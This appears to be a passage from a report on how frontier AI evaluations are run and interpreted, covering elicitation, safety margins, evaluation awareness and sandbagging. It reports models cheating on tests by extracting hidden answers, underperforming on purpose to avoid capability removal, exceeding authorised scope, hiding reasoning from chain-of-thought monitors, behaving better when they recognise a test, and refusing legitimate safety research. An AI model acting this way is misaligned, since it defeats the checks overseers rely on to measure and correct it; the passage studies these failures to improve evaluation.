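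Language models already clearly help beginners with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, as in the medical study. A quiz score that overstates what a beginner would achieve in a laboratory in 2025 can therefore still be a reasonable warning about computer-based work or about a more skilled user.

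Realistic trials take so long that evaluators often have to choose between a realistic test of an old model and an artificial test of a new one. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, between its estimates for two biology question sets ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). But the trial occupied four people for over a year, and models change faster than that. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

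### Uses without a task

A use can also have no test at all. Troubleshooting quizzes, for example, give the model a problem to solve, so they don't test whether it can decide which experiment to run next, as a working scientist must. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests that decision with 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. The model is given everything the laboratory knew at the time, except its scientists' conclusions and next steps. The best two models met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

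The exact scores deserve little weight because there were only 20 tasks, each run once per model by a company that is looking for partners. The more useful lesson is that a model can do well on the existing questions and badly on a closely related skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar point about benchmarks built from charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Such benchmarks may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday laboratory work.

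In both cases, someone noticed that a task was missing from the tests and wrote it. Until someone does the same for a new use, the developer will have no score that shows whether the system is bad at it or dangerously good at it.

### The system-safety objection

Some engineers think that writing better test tasks does not address the main problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report from the perspective of system safety, a discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system, which includes the people who use a model, their organisation, its procedures and its surroundings. On this view, evaluators can test a model's reliability in isolation, but not its safety.

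Dobbe gives two examples of errors that come from confusing reliability with safety. AI weather forecasts for aviation can be wrong without causing accidents, because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes, so judging safety by the forecasts' error rate would overstate the danger. Facial recognition can identify people almost perfectly, and that accuracy can do serious harm in the hands of someone who wants to persecute them. A reliability test would miss that danger. A system can be judged safe only in a particular setting, and a general-purpose model comes without one, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, more specialised systems for many safety-critical jobs.

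The medical and laboratory studies support much of this, because their results depended heavily on who used the model and for what. The main reply is that a model still makes a definite contribution to a hazard, which evaluators can measure. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says the whole path's risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

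A snapshot can limit the possibilities even so. The chance of completing a series of steps is the product of the chances of completing each one, given success at the steps before:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If AI helps with only one step, it can at most raise the chance of success at that step from p to 1, which multiplies the overall chance by at most 1/p. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect help with that step alone would multiply the chance of finishing the whole sequence by at most about 1.8 (1/0.553). A test showing that the model gives bad advice on a step would lower the limit further, provided the evaluator had tried hard enough to get good advice and the model was not behaving differently because it recognised a test.

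The same formula shows how snapshots can understate a risk. If AI made each of five steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise almost sixfold. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of such compounding across their three core tasks, but with only nine successes in total, they could easily have missed it. A multiplier also doesn't show the size of the initial risk, which depends on barriers along the rest of the path that no test of the model can measure.

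Tests also need to stay hard enough to separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how well each question does this. Many questions no longer separate models, but a group of difficult ones still does, and recent models have improved mostly on those. The link between these questions and real-world danger is still a theory, so the results are better evidence that something has changed than of how much danger there is.

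This reply works best when an attacker needs something scarce that the model might supply, such as expert advice. It does little to address Dobbe's facial recognition example, where the model works as intended and the harm depends on who has it. For that kind of hazard, someone has to examine the setting where the model is used. Before offering patients a chatbot, a hospital can run its own version of the medical study with its own patients and staff. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every organisation that will use it, and often does not know which organisations those will be.

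## Why measured capability depends on the evaluator's effort

An evaluator who has found the right task still has to get the model's best work on it. A model that is able to do the task may fail because the prompt was confusing, the software around it lost track of earlier steps, or the test ended too soon. *Elicitation* is the work of removing these causes of failure. Evaluators can nearly always do more of it, so a capability score is a lower bound. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks under one set-up, someone with a better set-up may get the same model to solve 70%, perhaps after its release.

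### Prompts, examples and tools

Rewriting the prompt takes little besides staff time. It helps most when a model has knowledge it fails to use, as the one-sentence hints in LabBench showed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) advises evaluators to keep revising prompts on practice tasks until they see no more avoidable failures and extra work brings little improvement. The practice tasks should not appear in the final test, because a prompt tuned to particular questions can raise the score without revealing general ability.

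An evaluator can also put worked examples in the prompt, and the model may pick up the method without further training. Writing examples for a dangerous task may require a scarce expert, and the gain is hard to predict. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

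Tools let a model do more than write text, such as search the web or run code, but the evaluator has to build a secure environment for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that could run its own code while playing puzzle games. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. This joint performance is usually the right thing to measure for risk assessment, since an attacker would have tools too.

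### Two scaffolds, two scores

The scaffold controls how a model uses its tools and what information is carried from one step to the next. A good scaffold takes engineering time to build, but it can make each run cheaper and more successful.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose goals and rules players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. Under the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

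| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

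The best score with each scaffold, 62.7% and 99.9%, came at a different setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum setting and from 54.8% to 99.9% at the high setting. An evaluator who had only the Standard scaffold could have raised the effort from low to maximum, seen the score level off in the low sixties, and concluded that Astra had reached its limit.

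OpenAI had already explained the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra and also saw a large effect.

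ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard scaffold compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score matters more for judging risk, because OpenAI's customers can use those features. Many people mistakenly mixed the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

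### More attempts

A model is more likely to complete a hard task if it gets more attempts, just as an attacker is more likely to succeed by trying the same prompt repeatedly. Each new attempt costs about as much to run as the first. Evaluators can also let a model submit several answers within one run, so it can build on its earlier work.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models on five benchmarks, allowing up to 999 submissions per run. They counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised the share of tasks solved by between 6.4 percentage points (on a set of hard maths problems) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields).

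Some of these gains depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. On medical questions, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have lost much of the benefit. Whether an evaluator should count the best of many attempts depends on whether the user could tell which one was best. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a beginner following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks that a step was wrong.

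### More computing per attempt

Evaluators usually cap the number of *tokens*, or short pieces of text, that a model can read and write during one attempt. A model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute ran with Irregular, a security company. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more computing. A single run at the 50-million cap still costs only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The main expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

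A low token cap also distorts which tasks a model appears able to do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a model uses thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long ones. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the model's *time horizon*, a popular measure of the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

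Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Two models that perform similarly at a small budget may therefore differ widely at a large one. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some tests because it makes results comparable over time, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Capped tests are a sensible way to track a trend, but they are poorly suited to finding out what a determined attacker could do.

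Extra computing raises scores much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget for the hard maths problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though they used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On the medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual also added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

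When a model's score stops rising with more inference compute, an evaluator has some reason to think that adding more of the same won't help. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds such a plateau for models from every release period it examines, although newer models can use more compute before reaching it. But a plateau depends on the scaffold as well as the model, as Astra's results under the Standard scaffold show. Evaluators also don't always reach a plateau. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens, and expected it to improve further with more.

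### Further training

Further training, or *fine-tuning*, adjusts the model's internal settings using examples of the task. It is the most demanding method because the evaluator needs permission and technical access to change the model, computing power, and good examples. But it can remove refusals, teach the model to use a scaffold properly, and make it harder for the model to underperform deliberately. Goemans and colleagues write that tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning can all dramatically improve performance. *Safety Cases* (2024), which describes ways to argue that an AI system is safe, lets a developer call a model incapable of the test tasks only if it still fails them after being trained on them.

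The examples used to train a model limit what an evaluator can learn about its capabilities. A government might have a secret collection of software vulnerabilities that would teach the model far more than the evaluator's examples could. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can collect examples of attack methods that humans have not yet discovered. And if the examples demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the model, it may fail to learn that method even though it could use a different one.

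### When a success may not count

A score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes behind it are real. Leaked answers, lenient tests, and models that find a way around the task can all inflate a score. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

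METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

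The lowest estimate may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The highest estimate credits Sol with work it didn't do. But extracting hidden code is a skill that an evaluator of cyber risks would want to know about, so the same attempt can reasonably count as a failure in one evaluation and a success in another. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so some of the uncertainty may come from the set-up.

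### Why failure proves less than success

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart concluded from problems like these that evaluations can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. If a model fails to break into a test computer, for example, the evaluator cannot tell whether a different prompt, scaffold or round of training would have changed the result, because there is no principled way to know when elicitation is complete.

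In initial tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. Other researchers then gave the same model a new scaffold, Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Evaluators have since learned a lot about building scaffolds, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a set-up can still miss a large part of what a model can do.

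A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability. As with a red team that finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same effort succeeds with models known to have the capability. A model that fails after months of skilled work, with ample compute and further training, is less likely to have the capability than one that fails a single quick test. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is right if it means that failure never proves a capability is absent, but developers usually have to decide whether to release a model without proof.

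They also accept that the problem is smaller for misuse, because evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. And if the worry is that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, what humans can elicit is no longer the right limit, because the model might use abilities no evaluator found.

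### The reply from safety margins

Developers reply that they only need to show that a model falls short of a threshold at which it would be dangerous, not find the limit of its abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three ways to do this. The simplest is to show that the model consistently scores lower than an earlier one that the developer judged safe enough to release. If it doesn't, the developer can test whether the model lacks an ability that experts think an attacker would need from it (a "bottleneck"), such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. If the model lacks none of these abilities, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack with and without it.

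Goemans and colleagues, who worked at a research centre and at AISI rather than at a developer, set out in full how a developer could reason about a model's cyberattack risk. The developer starts with the easiest ways a model could cause serious harm, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One example is a non-expert with some technical background using a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses easier stand-in tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them. If the model cannot bring the non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, even after strong elicitation, the developer concludes that this route poses no unacceptable risk.

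The safety margin covers whatever the evaluator failed to elicit. Let s be the measured score, T the score at which the model would become dangerous, and g the most that anyone could add through better elicitation during the model's use. The argument works if

s + g < T

Easier tasks help because failing them suggests that a model is further from dangerous capability than failing harder ones would. Strong elicitation narrows the gap between measured and actual capability, and a cautious threshold allows for the gap that remains. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, uses early-warning evaluations and applies safeguards before its models reach the capability levels its safety framework defines as critical.

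METR reasoned in a similar way about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model also had no important changes in its design or training incentives, so METR judged it a low-risk step beyond models it had already assessed. METR did not need a precise estimate, because even the top of the range was acceptable.

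### Which premises are weak

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind this kind of argument and proposes that regulators make developers defend each one. One assumption is that the evaluator has considered every important route to harm. This is hard to ensure because governments often keep attack methods secret, and Goemans and colleagues concede that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance. They suggest watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. But a developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, and a company would have strong commercial reasons to delay withdrawing any model.

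The dangerous task must also require the skills that the stand-in tasks test. A model that fails a hacking puzzle can still be dangerous if an attacker could succeed without the skill the puzzle tests. Evaluators may also feel pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside review of the choice.

The weakest premise is probably the size of the margin, because nobody knows g, the amount a score could still rise with better elicitation. AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the danger threshold were 20%, the 15-point margin measured at the smaller budget would be too small, because the larger budget adds 25 points. Real gains have been at least that big. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt score by 66 points, and AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon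 grew sevenfold though the models hadn't changed. The margin also has to hold for as long as people use the model, while scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper. A developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, but this helps only if it can still restrict access.

Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids having to estimate g directly, because both may gain from better elicitation. But newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can make a new model look much closer to its predecessor than it is. The comparison also depends on the predecessor having been correctly judged safe. METR relied on such comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol after its own measurement failed. Based on the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research, and so fell short of OpenAI's Critical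 threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on evidence from the company under assessment.

Developers who use tests to decide whether to continue training must also assume that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to establish this rigorously, since the signs and the ability could appear at the same time, or both could appear between two tests. Testing more often reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

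Even supporters of these arguments make modest claims for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one but says it might not be sufficient or sound even for near-future systems. The reply is strongest for models that fail easy tasks by a wide margin, but the best models increasingly do not. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues used the cybersecurity apprentice as their example of a threshold. By March 2026, AISI was reporting that leading models could frequently complete apprentice-level cyber tasks and occasionally tasks requiring ten years of experience. The developer of such a model can move to a harder test and a higher threshold, if it can justify them, or show that the model's safeguards work instead of arguing that the model is incapable.

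## Models that recognise a test or underperform on purpose

A safety margin allows for ability that the evaluator failed to draw out, but it offers much less protection if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Drivers check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car, so an examiner who counts mirror checks will overestimate how careful they usually are. A language model can also recognise a test from signs such as a multiple-choice format or a tool that makes misbehaviour unusually easy.

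### Recognising a test, reacting to it and scoring low on purpose

*Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can check for it by mixing tests with real conversations and seeing whether the model can tell them apart. Recognition alone doesn't invalidate a result, just as an arithmetic exam still measures arithmetic when students know they are taking an exam.

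A test result is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognised the test. Comparing conversations in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't provides weak evidence of this, because an alarming scenario could cause both the suspicion and the good behaviour. The evaluator has to vary how strongly the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

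*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. To show that a model is sandbagging, an evaluator has to prove that it can do better than it did, and rule out weak elicitation and ordinary mistakes as reasons for the poor result.

Recognising a benchmark can also raise a model's score, because the model may look for the answers instead of working them out. Anthropic found unintended solutions of this general kind in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved check later found three that the first check had missed in one set of results.

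### How well models tell tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The real ones came mostly from public collections of chats and coding sessions. Each model's score (the AUROC) is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

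An earlier study by Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the earlier study's best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model works as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not show how fast models are improving.

The choice of real transcripts affects the results. When six models judged one another's coding sessions, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. The wording of the question also affects the results. A set of questions chosen because it worked well on one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

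Recognising a test doesn't require much insight when the test is an exam. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remarks that a prompt looks like a test question from remarks that someone is evaluating the model. In response to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B made the first kind of remark 34.5% of the time and never made the second. In response to the harmful requests in HarmBench, it made the first kind 0.5% of the time and the second 14% of the time. A model might treat an exam question the same way whether it came from an evaluator or a student doing homework. Suspicion about the purpose of a harmful request is a more serious problem for safety tests.

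Asking a model whether it is being tested can also suggest to it that it is. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Why silence proves little

Evaluators can also count how often a model brings up testing unprompted, either in its answer or in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated jobs in which a model helps with research inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without a chain of thought and 36.3% with one. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its chain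 of thought.

The rate can change a lot during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements, which show a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5. These percentages come from different scenarios and counting methods, so they are useful for tracking one model but not for ranking several.

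A fall in how often models mention being tested is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test in 2.3% of AISI's conversations, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%, as Donnelly and colleagues report. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would conclude that the newer model noticed fewer tests. We still can't tell from the later answers what Opus 4.6 had noticed during the task itself, because the question may have prompted it to look again.

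A model may fail to mention a test for simple reasons. If it writes no chain of thought, it has little opportunity to do so. The testing method can also remove mentions. Souly and colleagues used a second model to run their scenarios, and it could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model became suspicious. The final conversations therefore tended to contain fewer mentions, so they also reported the rate across all versions.

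Anthropic's system cards, its reports on testing each model, show that the problem persisted in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, the company describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". When a model often voices this awareness, evaluators at least know that their results may be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess one Anthropic model's alignment because the model voiced awareness so often.

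### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some evidence supports sceptics who argue that recognising a test often makes no difference to a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues noticed that models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task, and later wrote confidently as though the situation were real. Sonnet 4.5 also refused much of the simulated safety research, and twice refused to help the researchers with their actual work. Two anecdotes don't establish much, but they suggest that at least some of the refusals were not just a response to being tested.

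Experiments that alter a model's internal recognition of a test provide stronger evidence. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the idea of a test, then weaken or strengthen it while the model answers, a method called *steering*. Donnelly and colleagues report that steering has changed safety-relevant behaviour, but that the size and even the direction of the change vary between models. Some other studies find much smaller effects.

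*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as evaluators fear. Results for Claude Mythos Preview were more mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Suppressing its recognition of tests made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally do.

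These results may overstate the effect of recognising a test. A feature for "suspicious content" could respond to both evaluators and criminals, so suppressing it might make the model less cautious about harmful requests in general. That would explain why cooperation with misuse rose while deception barely changed.

Evidence from unaltered models also suggests that some safety scores are too high. Bharadwaj summarises research by the company Goodfire and AISI, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. One comparison used two versions of the OLMo-3 model that differ only in some additional training. Recognising a test probably has little effect on many behaviours, as sceptics argue, but an evaluator cannot assume this for a new model or a new kind of harm.

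A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Let m be the misbehaviour rate in a test and r the share of test conversations that the model recognises. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining conversations:

rate when the model does not recognise a test = m / (1 − r)

If the model recognises 45.5% of the conversations as tests, the rate in the others is about 1.8 times the measured rate. If it recognises 90%, the rate in the others is ten times the measured rate. Recognition also weakens a clean result. If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 clean independent prompts, only about 100 provide evidence, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% instead of 0.3%.

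This correction assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise are typical of real use. These tests may be the blandest ones, with the least opportunity for harm. The evaluator also has to estimate r, which is difficult for the reasons above.

False alarms limit how much a model's ability to recognise tests can distort their results. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests but also 20% of real conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Only about 0.4% of the conversations it flags would be tests. If it behaved especially well whenever it flagged a conversation, it would also do so in a fifth of its real conversations. This is less reassuring if the model misbehaves only when it is very confident that nobody is testing it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss such a model.

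### Models trained to hide a skill

Apollo Research found that GPT-5 underperformed on purpose in some tests to avoid having capabilities removed, because that would have hindered a long-term goal (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*). The goals in the model's instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so the finding shows that GPT-5 can underperform on purpose in a constructed situation, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

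To test whether evaluators could catch sandbagging, researchers need models whose true ability they know. They can, for example, train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. If its score rises when they supply the password, the model must still have the skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used this method in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three did not but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on one of the tests. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without knowing the password or how the models had been trained.

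In that time the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models let it catch the sandbagger it had missed. It still got only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

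Further training was much better at recovering hidden skills than at identifying which models were hiding them. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Training on other tests, where the models had not been underperforming, did not recover the skills, and neither did training the models to stop refusing requests. An evaluator therefore seems to need a correct demonstration of the task on which the model is underperforming.

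The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous the model is can use the higher score either way, but this ambiguity is a serious problem for one who wants to know whether the model can be trusted.

Taylor and colleagues warn that their success at recovering skills may not carry over to other models. Both sandbagging models in the final contest were versions of one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. The red team had also directly built in the underperformance. A model that sandbagged to protect a goal of its own might be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan, or harder to correct if it resisted the training.

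### More realistic tests

A model cannot change its behaviour in response to a test it does not recognise. Souly and colleagues tried to make their simulations match Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by studying its tools and the requests it sends. They then paired real transcripts of AISI staff using Claude Code with simulated transcripts of similar tasks, and asked models to identify the simulated one in each pair. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

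The models were much better at recognising a test when the simulated task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that, in open models, the plausibility of the task affected recognition more than the realism of the scenario. Imitating the tools and user more closely cannot fully solve this problem, because some of the dangers that evaluators most want to study arise in situations that models rarely encounter. If models start to encounter these situations regularly in real use, they may become as suspicious of them as they are of the tests, and the tests would again be representative.

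Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. The models could tell these scenarios from ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the realistic setting might suggest.

Evaluators can instead start from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the AI's last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even when they replaced the last nine messages. Situations in which serious misbehaviour is possible are also rare in real usage. When the new model takes an action that the original did not, the evaluator has to simulate what happens next, and the simulation may look unrealistic.

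In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also used a purpose-built test to check whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a zero is what one would expect from either a well-behaved model or one that recognises the test. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI updated the system card to warn that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings and should be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

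### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought may show an evaluator why the model is behaving well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two things an evaluator could find there. *Verbalised metagaming* is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful because it keeps a passing remark about grading from counting as cheating.

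Chain-of-thought monitoring still depends on the model writing its reasons down. OpenAI found that Astra can control what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra was also able to underperform without getting caught when OpenAI told it to. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do this but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in its reasoning, but concluded that auditors need ways to examine more than the chain of thought.

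### Measuring recognition inside the model

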